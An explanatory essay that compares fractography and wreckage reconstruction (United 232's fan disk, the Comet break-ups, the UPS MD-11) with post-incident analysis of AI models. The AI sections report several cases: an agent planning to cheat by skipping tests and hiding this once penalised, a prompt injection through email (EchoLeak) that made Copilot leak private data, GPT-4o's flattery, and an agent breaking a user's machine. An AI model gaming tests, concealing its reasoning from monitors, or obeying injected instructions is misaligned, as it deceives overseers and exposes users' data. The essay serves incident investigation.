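# Fractography and Wreckage Reconstruction Compared with Post-Incident Analysis of AI Models

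## What is left to examine after a part breaks or a model misbehaves

Fractography is the study of fracture surfaces to find out how and why a part broke. Engineers use it after machines, bridges and railway axles fail. Air accident investigators combine it with reconstruction, reassembling recovered wreckage to work out the order in which a structure broke up. Post-incident analysis of AI models is a much younger practice. After a model causes harm or nearly does, investigators examine the logs of what it did, and sometimes the model itself, to find the cause.

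### How metal breaks

A load is a force acting on a part. Stress is the load divided by the area that carries it, so the same load produces more stress where the part is thinner. Stress is also higher beside a hole, a notch or a sharp corner. When a single load raises the stress above what the material can bear, the part breaks by overload (accident reports often write "overstress"). The break's appearance depends on the metal. In the lecture notes *Failure Analysis and Fracture*, Erik Mueller explains the difference by whether it takes less energy to break the bonds between atoms or to rearrange the atoms. In a ductile metal, the atoms rearrange first. The part stretches and narrows, small voids open inside it, and the material between the voids tears, leaving a surface covered in microscopic dimples. A brittle metal snaps with almost no change of shape, and lines on its surface often fan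 out from the origin, the place where the fracture began.

A part can also break under loads it has carried safely thousands of times. This is called fatigue, and Iowa State University's *Fatigue Properties* divides it into three stages. First, repeated loading shifts thin layers of metal back and forth near a point of concentrated stress, leaving tiny steps on the surface where microscopic cracks can start. Some of these cracks then join and grow a little with each load, at right angles to the strongest pull. Eventually too little intact metal remains to carry the load, and the part breaks all at once. This last stage is an ordinary overload, so a part that failed by fatigue usually has two different regions on its broken face.

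Engineers describe the severity of the stress at the tip of a crack by K = Yσ√(πa), where σ is the stress in the part as a whole, a is the length of the crack and Y is a factor for its shape. The part breaks when K reaches the material's fracture toughness. Until then, the crack lengthens with each load cycle by C(ΔK)ⁿ, where ΔK is the swing in K over the cycle, C is a constant of the material and n is about 3 for steel and 3 to 4 for aluminium. Growth speeds up because K rises as the crack gets longer.

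In one of Mueller's exercises, a crack in an aluminium plate would be very hard to see for nearly all the load cycles before the plate breaks. The plate has passed an ultrasonic inspection that could have missed a crack 0.01 millimetres long. If it had such a crack, 350,000 cycles of moderate load would lengthen the crack to only about 0.22 millimetres. Under a heavier load, the plate would then last about 3,500 more cycles and break when the crack was 3.4 millimetres long.

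A fracture leaves two surfaces, with a ridge on one wherever there is a hollow on the other. If fire or corrosion ruins one surface, investigators may still be able to examine the other. Nowak's *Physical Fit / Fracture Match Analysis* compares the match to a lock and key, and forensic examiners use it to prove that two fragments were once one object. The trade publication I-Connect007 advises against pressing the pieces back together because the faces can damage each other on contact, which may already have happened if the part kept moving after it cracked. The surface detail is very fine, and according to Warren Forensics' *Fracture Surface Protection* (2013), one badly placed scratch can erase features that show how the fracture developed over time.

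If a fracture surface survives, its fatigue region tends to be smoother than the rest and is sometimes discoloured, and the metal beside it has not stretched. The region may also have beach marks (bands) and striations (microscopic ridges), which investigators can use to work out how the crack advanced.

Telling fatigue from overload matters most in a wreck, where nearly everything is broken, mostly by the crash itself. In 1977 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil transport accidents, sent steel parts from the tail section of a small aircraft to the National Bureau of Standards, a government laboratory. The laboratory's *Examination of Components From a Mahler-Weber PJ-260 Aircraft* found fatigue in one of the fractures and ductile overload in all the others. Fatigue takes many load cycles, so the fatigue crack had probably been growing before the accident.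 It was the natural place to look for the start of the failure, although its age alone doesn't show that it was the cause.

### How a language model is trained and run

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them to numbers. The model then combines these numbers, layer by layer, with its weights, which are numbers set during training. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), modest by current standards, has 16 billion weights. The intermediate results for a particular input are called activations. The final result is a probability for every token that could come next.

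The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. This is called sampling, and a long answer takes thousands of these draws. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and a number called the seed fixes the sequence of random choices. Without a fixed seed, the same question can easily get different answers. The computer normally overwrites the activations as it reuses its memory, but anyone who has the weights and the exact input can compute them again.

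The weights start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the developer's software runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more likely. Further training on worked examples teaches the model to respond as an assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, people, other models or automatic tests score the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the score applies to the whole attempt, training can strengthen a habit that happened to accompany success as well as the skill that produced it. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour down as a rule, and an investigator generally can't find it in any single weight.

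Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If a behaviour is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, the training between them is the first place to look for the cause. Some projects publish their checkpoints. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* comes with checkpoints from every major stage, from pre-training to reinforcement learning, and outsiders can also use checkpoints to retrace the later training of the models in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). *SwaFlow* (2026), which covers language models of a less common design, goes further by providing 386 complete training states from which anyone can resume training, along with the order of the training data.

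Such records can later change. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On* (2026) reports that some documents in the published data for reproducing one of the models in Olmo 3, another open family, were replaced with a placeholder after training. That training can therefore no longer be repeated exactly from the published data. For most commercial models, outsiders have neither the checkpoints nor the data.

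### What an agent's transcript contains

Many of the incidents that need investigating involve agents, models that act through tools such as a web browser, a command line or a bank account. Ordinary software around the model, called the scaffolding, assembles the input, carries out the actions the model writes, and feeds the results back in as new input. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions a case in which an agent with access to a user's machine changed the system until the computer no longer worked.

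The stored record of one such run is its transcript. According to Ezell and colleagues, a full transcript should include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, every web page or file that entered the model's input, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results, and when each of these events occurred. Re-running the incident also requires the exact model version, the temperature, the seed, and the state of the tools, including details such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some agents also keep a memory that changes from one task to the next, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends recording those changes in a tamper-resistant form.

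Even a complete log of one session can lack relevant information about earlier ones. Ezell and colleagues point out that if an agent works in a browser and the log consists of screenshots, investigators may be unable to tell whether the user or the agent agreed to a data policy in an earlier session.

Of the evidence a model leaves, the written reasoning, or chain of thought, looks most like an explanation. It can be very informative. During an evaluation, one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. But the chain of thought is sampled in the same way as the rest of the model's output, and it does not always reflect what drove the final action. Training can make it even less reliable. The same research found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. An investigator therefore has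 to check the chain of thought like any other evidence about the cause.

### Four questions for an investigator

Investigators of broken aircraft and of misbehaving models want answers to much the same questions:

- What happened, and in what order?
- By what mechanism did it happen?
- What in manufacture or training made it possible?
- Where else could it happen?

The answers can come from quite different evidence, and they need not arrive in that order. In November 2025, for example, UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 freighter, crashed at Louisville, killing fifteen people. Surveillance video showed the left engine and its pylon, the structure that holds it under the wing, coming off just after the nose lifted. Data from the flight recorder placed the separation about 20 seconds before the recording ended. The broad order of events was therefore clear early on, without microscopic examination.

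The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* described four fractures in the two lugs, or metal eyes, at the rear of the pylon. Three contained fatigue cracks. The fourth was entirely due to overload, which would fit if that part broke only after the others had weakened. The lugs held a bearing, and its outer ring had split in two. In the later *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update*, the NTSB reported that fatigue covered about 75% of the ring's fracture surface. The cracks had started all the way round the ring, at the edge of a groove that was part of the design.

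Besides the metal itself, the causes included a misjudgment of risk that no fracture surface could have shown. In 2011 Boeing told airlines of four earlier failures of such bearings, each starting at the same groove, and judged that they did not endanger flight. Boeing and the US aviation regulator have since acknowledged that they misunderstood the risk, according to the Associated Press report *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (ABC News, 2026). The regulator did not wait for any of this to be established, because other aircraft might fail the same way. Within four days of the accident it barred MD-11s from flying until they passed inspection, and six days after that it added the DC-10 because of its similar design.

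Manufacturing can leave a more direct trace. *NTSB Accident Investigations Involving Fatigue Fractures Initiating from Subsurface Defects* (Fox, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the NTSB's laboratory sees 50 to 100 fatigue fractures a year, most of which start at the surface of the part. A few start inside the metal, at a flaw that was there before the part entered service. One railway axle broke from a void left by casting. The laboratory measured the void in three dimensions and used its shape in a computer model of the stresses around it.

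On the AI side, EchoLeak shows the limits of public information. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's email, and Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal private information without the user doing anything. That sequence of events is clear, but Ezell and colleagues could not identify the mechanism behind it. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway, and each failure would need a different repair. The scaffolding had let the email in and the information out, but its design is not public. It was also not well understood which other emails would have worked. They wrote that investigators would need the logs, the model's reasoning and a record of changes to Copilot's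 defences to learn more.

Investigators with access to a model's weights and training records cannot always establish why it misbehaved. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter its users. The company had this access but offered only the hypothesis that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem in combination.

### What survives a failure

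A physical failure creates its own evidence, which is unique and often damaged. The evidence about an AI model can be copied and run again, but it exists only if someone arranged to keep it. The cases test whether this contrast holds.

A crack forms its surfaces as it grows, whether or not anyone expects an investigation. Each crack leaves only one pair, and the accident that exposes them may also burn them, as happened to the bearing from flight 2976. In the words of Advanced Materials & Processes (2026), a magazine for materials engineers, "Once the evidence is gone, it is gone forever." Examination can also destroy evidence. Fox and colleagues report that the NTSB's laboratory cut through the origin of the crack in a broken turbocharger wheel, then milled into a speck of foreign material with an ion beam to identify it.

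Weights and transcripts are files, so an investigator can experiment on a copy without touching the original. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists. Transcripts are kept for less time. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) suggests that capturing all the relevant evidence may take continuous monitoring. This raises privacy problems, and the business that deploys a model may still be unable to see everything its users enter.

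Aircraft also carry records planned long in advance because an investigator might want them. The data recorder on flight 2976 held about 450 measurements from each moment of the aircraft's last 24 flights.

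## How a crack's history was read from the fan disk of United Flight 232

On 19 July 1989 a titanium disk burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa. The failure disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the control surfaces. The crew steered to the Sioux City airport by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, but the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died. According to the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990), a fatigue crack had been growing in the disk since early in its service life, which began in 1972. Investigators based that conclusion largely on marks too small to see without a microscope.

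### The marks and how they form

Metal consists of small, tightly packed crystals called grains. A crack can tear through the grains, split them along flat planes or run between them, and the fracture surface looks different in each case.

Tearing leaves dimples, because each face keeps half of every void that opened in the metal. Mueller shows that the dimples' shape depends on the load. A straight pull makes them round, while shear, in which the two sides slide past each other, stretches them in the direction of sliding.

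Splitting produces cleavage facets, which are small flat faces where the crack followed a plane of atoms through a grain. Parrington explains in *Fractography of Metals and Plastics* that cleavage occurs in metals with certain crystal structures. If the crack runs between the grains instead, the fracture is called intergranular and its surface looks like rock candy. Intergranular fracture is typical of steel that hydrogen has made brittle and of many cases of stress corrosion cracking, in which tension and a corrosive environment act together. An investigator who finds it will look for a chemical cause as well as a mechanical one.

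Some marks are visible to the naked eye. A fast brittle crack advances at several slightly different levels, and the ridges left where these levels meet fan out from the origin. In some parts the ridges form chevrons, nested Vs that point back to the origin. Ratchet marks are small steps on a fatigue surface. They form when fatigue cracks start side by side at slightly different heights and grow into one another, so an investigator who sees them knows that cracking began in more than one place.

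Striations form one load cycle at a time. As the load rises, the crack opens, the metal at its tip stretches, and the tip becomes blunt and moves forward a little. As the load falls, the surrounding metal squeezes the tip closed and folds it back into a sharp edge. The fold remains on the surface as a fine ridge, and the next cycle makes another ahead of it. Parrington writes that seeing striations in metal normally requires a magnification of 500 to 2,500 times, and that true striations never cross, which helps to tell them from other fine lines.

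Researchers have disagreed about whether a very slow crack advances on every load cycle or only after several. McEvily and Matsunaga's *On Fatigue Striations* (2010) reviewed the research and found no valid evidence for anything but cycle-by-cycle growth in steels and aluminium alloys. That conclusion does not cover the Flight 232 disk, which was made of titanium alloy.

Beach marks are much coarser than striations and are visible without a microscope. They form when the crack's growth rate changes, for example because the machine stops or its load changes, not with each load cycle. There can be thousands of striations between two neighbouring beach marks, and a part that always runs under the same conditions may have no beach marks. Mines Albi's *Crack initiation, propagation and failure analysis*, teaching material from a French engineering school, adds that beach marks do not appear when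 a crack grows in a vacuum, so oxidation of the exposed metal probably helps make them visible.

Beach marks and striations are easy to confuse. Beach marks can show where the crack front stood at different times, but the number of cycles has to come from the striations between them. In 2021 a fan blade broke in the engine of a United Boeing 777 near Denver, and the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, briefed reporters. AIN's news report *Investigators Find Metal Fatigue UAL 777s Failed Engine* (2021) describes the beach marks on the blade as a sign of how many cycles the aircraft had flown.

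### From striation spacing to a number of flights

The growth law from the previous section gives the crack's advance per load cycle. With a for the crack's length and N for the number of cycles, it reads

da/dN = C(ΔK)ᵐ

where m is the exponent written as n above. If each cycle leaves one striation, the spacing between striations, s, is a direct measurement of da/dN at that point on the surface. A narrow strip of width da then contains da/s striations. Adding up the strips from one crack length to another gives the number of cycles the crack took to grow between them:

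N = ∫ da/s(a)

To estimate the total number of striations without counting each one, an analyst measures their spacing at several places along a line from the origin, plots striations per millimetre against distance, and takes the area under the curve.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the spacing rises in proportion to the crack's length, from 0.1 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) at a length of 0.5 millimetres to 1 micrometre at 5 millimetres. The spacing is then the length divided by 5,000, and the integral comes to 5,000 × ln(5/0.5), or about 11,500 cycles. At one large load cycle per flight and five flights a day, the crack would have taken a little over six years to grow 4.5 millimetres.

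The result depends heavily on the smallest striations, which are the hardest to see. In this example the crack takes about 3,500 cycles to double in length, whether it grows from 0.5 to 1 millimetre or from 2.5 to 5. An analyst who could see striations only from 1 millimetre onwards would count about 8,000 cycles and date the crack nearly two years too late. The example assumes that spacing rises in proportion to crack length, which corresponds to m = 2. For most metals m is higher, so the crack spends an even larger share of its life at small sizes. Neither count includes the time the crack took to reach 0.5 millimetres.

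### Finding the disk and the origin

The disk held the large fan blades at the front of the engine. It weighed about 168 kilograms and was 81 centimetres across, with a 28-centimetre hole in the middle. Engineers call the thick part of the disk around this hole the bore. As the disk spins, the blades pull outwards on the rim and the metal stretches around the disk's circumference. This stress is greatest on the inner surface of the bore.

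The disk was missing from the wreckage at the airport. People living near Alta, Iowa, had reported parts falling on farmland, and by the next day searchers had recovered many smaller pieces of the engine there. The disk was not found until mid-October, in two pieces in cornfields in the same area. They made up the whole disk except for one of the posts between the blade slots. The pieces lay south of the aircraft's track, where calculations of their fall in the wind on the day of the crash had predicted.

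The NTSB could tell without the disk which engine parts had disabled the aircraft. Its investigators rebuilt the tail on a wooden frame in a hangar and recorded the holes in it. They compared the holes with a photograph a resident had taken during the approach, which showed damage from before the crash. They also found smears of titanium alloy on the cut lines of two of the three hydraulic systems. The fan was made of titanium alloy, but the structure around the engine was not. The third system's pumps were attached to the failed engine, and parts of them had fallen near Alta.

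Two main fractures had released about a third of the disk's rim. One ran around the disk and was caused entirely by overload. The other ran almost straight from the bore to the rim and was also mostly overload, but it had a patch of fatigue at the bore. Investigators could therefore work out the order of events. The fatigue crack grew until the disk broke from bore to rim. That break put a bending load on the remaining metal, and a segment tore away. The rest of the disk was then badly out of balance and left the engine on the other side. Marks on the steel ring around the fan showed where the smaller piece had burst through.

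The crack had started at a small cavity in the surface of the bore. Part of the fatigue region around the cavity was slightly discoloured, and its size became important later. The NTSB's measurements, converted from inches, were:

| Feature | Length along the bore | Depth into the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Cavity at the origin | 1.4 mm | 0.4 mm |
| Discoloured part of the crack | 12.1 mm | 4.6 mm |
| Whole fatigue crack | 31.5 mm | 14.2 mm |

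The metal around the cavity contained too much nitrogen. The disk's alloy is normally a mixture of two crystal forms, alpha and beta, in about equal amounts. Excess nitrogen produces a hard, brittle lump of alpha called a hard alpha inclusion. The lump melts at a much higher temperature than the metal around it, so it can survive when the manufacturer remelts the ingot to remove such defects. Titanium absorbs that much nitrogen only when molten. The defect must therefore have formed while the ingot was being made, before the disk was shaped.

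It was less obvious how the cavity had formed. The NTSB concluded that hard alpha had filled it, or nearly filled it, and had come out during final machining or shot peening, which bombards a surface with small pellets to help it resist cracking. Tiny cracks ran parallel to the cavity's floor, and parts of the floor were dented, as shot peening would explain. If the material had fallen out during the accident, the whole floor should have looked freshly broken. If it had worked loose in service, the tiny cracks should have run in other directions. If the original metal had contained a hole that size, General Electric, which made the engine, should have found it when inspecting the part with ultrasound.

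General Electric had inspected the disk with ultrasound and etched its surface with acid, which makes patches of abnormal metal visible, but it did both before cutting the disk to its final shape. The NTSB concluded that the flaw would have been apparent if the company had etched the finished part.

### The striation count

The surface was hard to interpret close to the cavity, where brittle patches without striations alternated with bands that had them up to about 0.6 millimetres from the bore. Farther out, the striations generally became more widely spaced, as expected when a crack speeds up. Areas of much finer striations also appeared from about 3.7 millimetres. The investigators called the fine striations minor and the widely spaced ones major.

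They plotted the density of the major striations along a line outwards from the origin and measured the area under the plot, which is the integral above. The estimate was nearly equal to the disk's 15,503 take-offs and landings. The NTSB took this to mean that the defect had cracked when the engine first ran at full thrust and that the crack had grown on every flight since.

The report doesn't give the count or a margin of error, so a reader can't judge how close "nearly equal" was. The comparison also has to support two claims, that each flight left one major striation and that the crack began on the first flights. If a flight typically left two, the same total would mean that the crack began about halfway through the disk's life. One striation per flight is the more natural reading, because the engine goes from rest to full thrust and back once per flight. General Electric also calculated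 that a defect slightly larger than the cavity could have started to grow the first time the disk was loaded, which supports the early start.

The crack's early start also explains why the disk failed so long before the end of its predicted life. General Electric had calculated that a disk without defects would last at least 54,000 cycles before a crack started, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved a third of that, 18,000 cycles. This disk contained an inclusion, so the crack began to grow effectively at once.

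### How large the crack was at the last inspection

United had inspected the disk 760 flights before the accident, in February or April 1988 (the NTSB report gives both months). In this method, called fluorescent penetrant inspection, a worker coats the part with a thin oil containing a fluorescent dye, removes the excess, and applies a developer that draws the remaining oil back out of any cracks. The cracks glow under ultraviolet light. The disk passed, as it had in five earlier inspections. Investigators needed to determine how large the crack had been at the time.

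The fracture had the same texture inside and outside the discoloured area, so a change in the way the crack grew could not explain the colour. The NTSB knew of nothing in normal operation that could explain it either, and concluded that some step in the inspection had stained the crack as far as it then reached. One possibility was the alkaline bath used to clean the disk beforehand. The edge of the stain therefore marked the extent of the crack, as a beach mark does, but at a known date.

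General Electric's calculation of crack growth put the crack's length at the last inspection at 12.6 millimetres, close to the stain's 12.1. United calculated a smaller crack, but the NTSB considered its assumptions about the material and the loads unrealistic. Each company's estimate happened to suit its interests, since a larger crack would have been easier for United's inspector to find. The stain was therefore valuable because it did not depend on either company's model.

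Chemists also looked for traces of penetrant, the inspection fluid, on the fracture surface. They found phosphate compounds that are ingredients of the penetrant United had used, and confirmed two of them in the water used to rinse the surface. Engine oil contains a different kind of phosphate, so they could rule it out as the source. The penetrant had evidently entered the crack, so the crack must have been open at the surface. The residue could have come from an earlier inspection, so the estimate of the crack's size in 1988 still depends on the stain and the calculation.

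If the NTSB read the stain correctly, the crack took 14,743 flights to reach 4.6 millimetres deep, its depth at the disk's last inspection in 1988, and only 760 more to reach 14.2 millimetres, when the disk burst. About two-thirds of its final depth therefore came in the last 5% of the disk's life. At the 1988 inspection, the crack was large enough that a proper inspection would probably have found it. General Electric's calculation suggests that it would normally have been detectable at several earlier inspections too, although the unusual metal at the origin may have made it harder to see.

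United suggested that its inspector might have missed the crack because of shot peening, not because of a faulty inspection. Peening leaves the surface of a part in compression, which could hold a crack closed and keep the dye out. The company looked for other peened titanium parts with large cracks that the method had missed, but found only parts with cracks too small for the method to detect. The traces of penetrant also count against this explanation.

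The NTSB could only suggest why the inspection missed the crack. United's workers hung the disk from a cable through its bore. The cable covered part of the bore's surface, and the workers had to jerk the disk upwards to turn it. The inspector may not have turned it far enough to treat and view the whole bore. Developer powder may have dropped from the cable and hidden the crack. The inspector may also have looked only briefly at the bore, because inspections of these disks rarely produced glowing marks there but often produced them near the blade slots, where the disk's shape caused them. The fracture surface was good evidence of the crack's size on the day of the inspection, but not of what the inspector did.

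### The trail through the manufacturing records

To find out which other disks might have the same defect, the NTSB had to trace the metal to its source. The disk's serial number was MPO 00385. Alcoa, which forged it, had recorded it as one of eight disks made from a single ingot that the Titanium Metals Corporation (TIMET) melted in February 1971. The eight had serial numbers ending in 381 to 388. General Electric's records, however, contained no disk 381 and two disks numbered 385.

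General Electric had rejected one of these two disks in June 1971 because an ultrasonic inspection showed a possible flaw. The other passed its inspections that autumn and left in a new engine. The rejected disk could not have been installed in that engine by mistake, because it was at an outside laboratory from 7 to 31 January 1972 and the engine was shipped on 22 January. The possible flaw was also in a different part of the disk from the crack. General Electric later cut up the rejected disk and found no defect.

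The source of the metal was harder to settle. General Electric's list of critical parts had two entries for number 385, one with the TIMET ingot and the other with an ingot from a different supplier, Reactive Metals Incorporated (RMI). RMI had melted its ingot partly in argon instead of a vacuum. The FAA had restricted the use of such metal in rotating parts after a fan disk made from it broke up on a DC-8 in Rome in 1970. But according to Alcoa's records, Alcoa first cut the RMI metal two months after the finished disk had left General Electric, and used it only for airframe parts.

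TIMET argued that the chemistry of the failed disk did not match its products. It said its metal should have contained more sulphur and phosphorus than the disk did, because it processed titanium with sulphur-rich water from Lake Mead and cleaned it with phosphoric acid. The NTSB had samples from seven of the disks coded to hide their identities from the laboratories. TIMET, RMI, Alcoa and General Electric each analysed the samples. The results suggested two groups, with the failed disk in a group of four. TIMET and General Electric said TIMET had not made those four. RMI said all seven could have come from one ingot with ordinary variation, and that its own ingot could not have been the source. Alcoa thought there was too little data to explain the differences. All four companies had an interest in the answer, and the NTSB could not determine whether the disks came from one ingot or several.

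General Electric began withdrawing the six related disks still in service before anyone found the pieces of the failed one, because a defect in the metal already seemed the probable cause. One of the six, number 388, contained a hard alpha inclusion of similar size with many tiny cracks, though none had begun to grow by fatigue. In September 1989 the FAA ordered inspections of the other disks most likely to be affected, which it identified by serial number. If the records had assigned some disks to the wrong ingot, the most dangerous ones could have stayed in service or waited too long for inspection.

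The members of the NTSB also disagreed about what to call the cause. The majority put the failure of United's inspection process first, because the process had not allowed enough for human error. One member, Jim Burnett, dissented. He listed the defective disk and General Electric's failure to detect it first, then United's failure to find the crack, then the aircraft's design, which had left all three hydraulic systems exposed to fragments from one engine. Burnett did not dispute where the crack had started or how it had grown, so more work on the fracture surface would not have settled which failure deserved the most weight.

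### Where the method fails

Flight 232 was a favourable case for reading a fracture. The marks survived three months in a field, the engine applied one dominant load per flight, and the airline's records gave the total number of flights to compare with the number of marks. Many fractures lack one or more of these advantages.

The marks may be missing or damaged. Total Materia, a reference site on materials, notes that the striations on some fatigue surfaces are too close together for the microscope to separate, and that on others the metal at the crack tip is not ductile enough to form a visible ripple. Rubbing between the two crack faces or corrosion can also remove striations after they form. Stress corrosion cracking can look like fatigue to the naked eye, and Mueller notes that it takes a microscope to tell them apart. When loads vary widely, as on a wing in turbulence, striations differ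 in width and the smallest load cycles may leave none, so it can be unclear how many striations correspond to one flight.

A young crack may leave no striations, even on a perfectly preserved surface. At first it follows planes within individual grains and leaves facets. Mueller describes this as typical of parts that fail after a very large number of relatively light loads, and as common in nickel superalloys, which manufacturers use for the hot parts of jet engines. Striations appear only after the crack changes to its later form of growth, so a count starts partway through the part's history. The NTSB notes that most parts without defects spend the greater part of their lives uncracked. Even a perfect count would cover only the last portion of such a part's life. The Flight 232 count came close to the disk's whole life because the inclusion had cracked so early.

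For this reason, Sumwalt was too optimistic about the broken 777 blade when he said, as quoted by AIN, that an electron microscope would let investigators count every cycle since the fatigue began. His investigators later counted the striations, according to Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure*, which also reported that the blade had flown 2,979 cycles since its last inspection. A reliable count above 2,979 would mean that the crack already existed at that inspection. A lower count would not rule this out, because the crack could have been growing for some time before it left its first striation.

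## How the Comet wreck was rebuilt and its failure repeated

In 1954 British investigators had to explain the loss of two Comet airliners that had made only about a thousand flights each. A crack that grows quickly under high stress leaves fewer of the usual signs of fatigue than the crack in Flight 232's disk did. At first, nobody had the part of either aircraft where the failure began. The investigators worked out the order of the break-up largely from marks that pieces of one aircraft had left on each other. They also repeatedly pressurised another Comet until its cabin burst.

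### The first explanations

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It entered service in May 1952 and cruised at more than 10,000 metres, twice as high as other airliners of the time. So that people could breathe, its cabin was kept at up to 57 kilopascals above the outside pressure, a difference about 50% greater than usual. Each flight pressurised and depressurised the cabin, which put one large load cycle on the skin.

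On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP left Rome for London. Twenty minutes later a radio message from the aircraft broke off in mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea off Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet flights. A committee of engineers from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board, which set airworthiness standards, looked for causes. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the committee considered vibrating control surfaces, gusts, faulty controls, fatigue in the wings, weak window panels and fire, and thought fire the most likely. The designers did not suspect the cabin's metal skin, because de Havilland had pressurised a section of cabin 18,000 times before it failed, and they expected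 a Comet to make about 10,000 flights.

De Havilland and BOAC modified the fleet to guard against every cause they could imagine. They even put steel plate around the turbines, although no turbine blade in this type of engine had ever failed. The minister allowed flights to resume on 23 March. Sixteen days later, G-ALYY crashed near Naples while climbing out of Rome towards Cairo, killing 21 people. Its wreckage lay about 1,000 metres down, too deep to salvage.

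The second loss narrowed the search because both aircraft had failed near the top of the climb, about the same time after leaving Rome, and G-ALYY had already received the modifications. The court later blamed nobody for the Comet's return to service, because it was not then the practice to ground a whole type after one unexplained accident. In 2025, by contrast, the US regulator stopped MD-11 flights within four days of an accident.

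### Sorting the damage

The Royal Navy searched the seabed off Elba at depths of about 130 to 180 metres, using underwater television for the first time in such work. By the end of August it had raised about 70% of the aircraft by weight. The Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), a government research centre at Farnborough, mounted the recovered pieces on frames in their original positions, which let its investigators follow damage from one piece to the next.

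The investigators first had to distinguish damage that occurred in the air from damage caused by the sea. Water had crushed the underside of the nose. The middle of the wing had landed upside down, and the rear fuselage had struck the water with its open end first. Only the middle of the wing had burned, and the pieces once attached to it were untouched, so the fire must have started after they separated. The state of the burnt metal suggested that the fire lasted about three minutes, roughly the time the wing would have taken to fall from 9,000 metres. The RAE also launched wooden models from a balloon, built to break in the suspected places. Their parts fell in much the same way as the aircraft's and landed in a similar pattern.

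One engine had lost its turbine disc as a result of the break-up, not as its cause. The other three engines had cracks in the same part of the hub that held the disc, so something outside the engines had probably damaged all four. De Havilland's engine company suspected that the wing had suddenly pitched nose-down. A spinning disc resists being tilted, and tilting it fast enough would bend its shaft. To test this, the company hung a running engine in a frame like a pendulum and let it swing. At nearly 180 degrees a second, the hub broke in the same way.

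Damage from the impact with the sea also misled Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer who made propellers. He saw places in the wreck where the glue between the skin and its stiffeners had failed, and argued that weak glue had caused the accident. The court rejected this. When the open rear fuselage hit the water, the effect inside was like an explosion, and every kind of fastening in that area failed, including the glue.

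### Which piece struck which

The best evidence for the order of events was on the wings. The upper surface of the left wing had smears of paint and scratches made by wreckage moving outwards from the cabin. The investigators matched one mark to the broken edge of a blue-painted piece of cabin wall, so that piece must already have been broken when it hit the wing.

Other scratches and impact marks continued across the break in the right wing, so the wing must have been whole when the debris struck it. The cabin had therefore burst before the wing broke. A thin upright plate on the left wing supported this. It was damaged only on the side facing the cabin, where particles of fibreglass and wood, probably from the cabin floor, had jammed into its joints. The metallurgist Paul Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, adds that the tail had marks from a coin and from carpet.

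These marks also ruled out the wings as the cause. The RAE had found that the Comet's wing was prone to fatigue near the wheel wells, but the wings had broken elsewhere, after the cabin.

The piece where the cabin had first split was still missing in July. A burst would probably have thrown some of the skin clear before the main wreckage fell, so the search moved back along the flight path towards Rome. The water there was too deep for the earlier methods, so the searchers used trawl nets. On 12 August an Italian fishing boat brought up part of the cabin roof containing two ADF windows, small windows that covered radio direction-finding aerials. The roof had split lengthwise through the corners of these windows.

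The investigators examined the torn edges and traced the split back to the rear ADF window. Near one corner they found fatigue at a countersunk bolt hole, a hole widened at the surface so that the bolt's head sits flush. The court thought the split probably began there but was not certain. At the opposite corner of the same window, the fracture passed through a small crack made during manufacture. The factory had drilled a hole at the end of this crack to stop it growing, and no witness could point to fatigue there.

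Pathologists from Pisa examined the 15 bodies that searchers had recovered and found injuries from explosive decompression and from impact with the aircraft. The burns occurred after death. These findings fit a cabin that burst before the fire, but they don't show why it burst. A bomb or a fault in the pressure controls could have caused similar injuries. The RAE looked for both and found no evidence of either.

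### The test in the water tank

Much of this wreckage was still on the seabed when Arnold Hall, the RAE's director, decided on 18 April to test a complete Comet cabin under repeated pressure. He regarded the test as one of several lines of inquiry. The RAE used the Comet G-ALYU, which had already made 1,230 pressurised flights.

The RAE pressurized the cabin with water instead of air. A Comet cabin bursting under compressed air would have released about as much energy as a 500-pound bomb, probably destroying the evidence of where the failure began. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it splits with much less violence, and engineers can usually repair it and test it again. To stop the weight of the water from distorting the cabin, the RAE put the fuselage in a tank, with the wings sticking out through the sides, and filled both together.

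For each simulated flight, pumps raised the cabin to its normal pressure difference and then lowered the pressure again, while hydraulic rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. According to Withey, each five-minute cycle represented a two-hour flight. About every thousand simulated flights, the RAE raised the pressure to a third above normal, as in the proof tests that airliners underwent in service.

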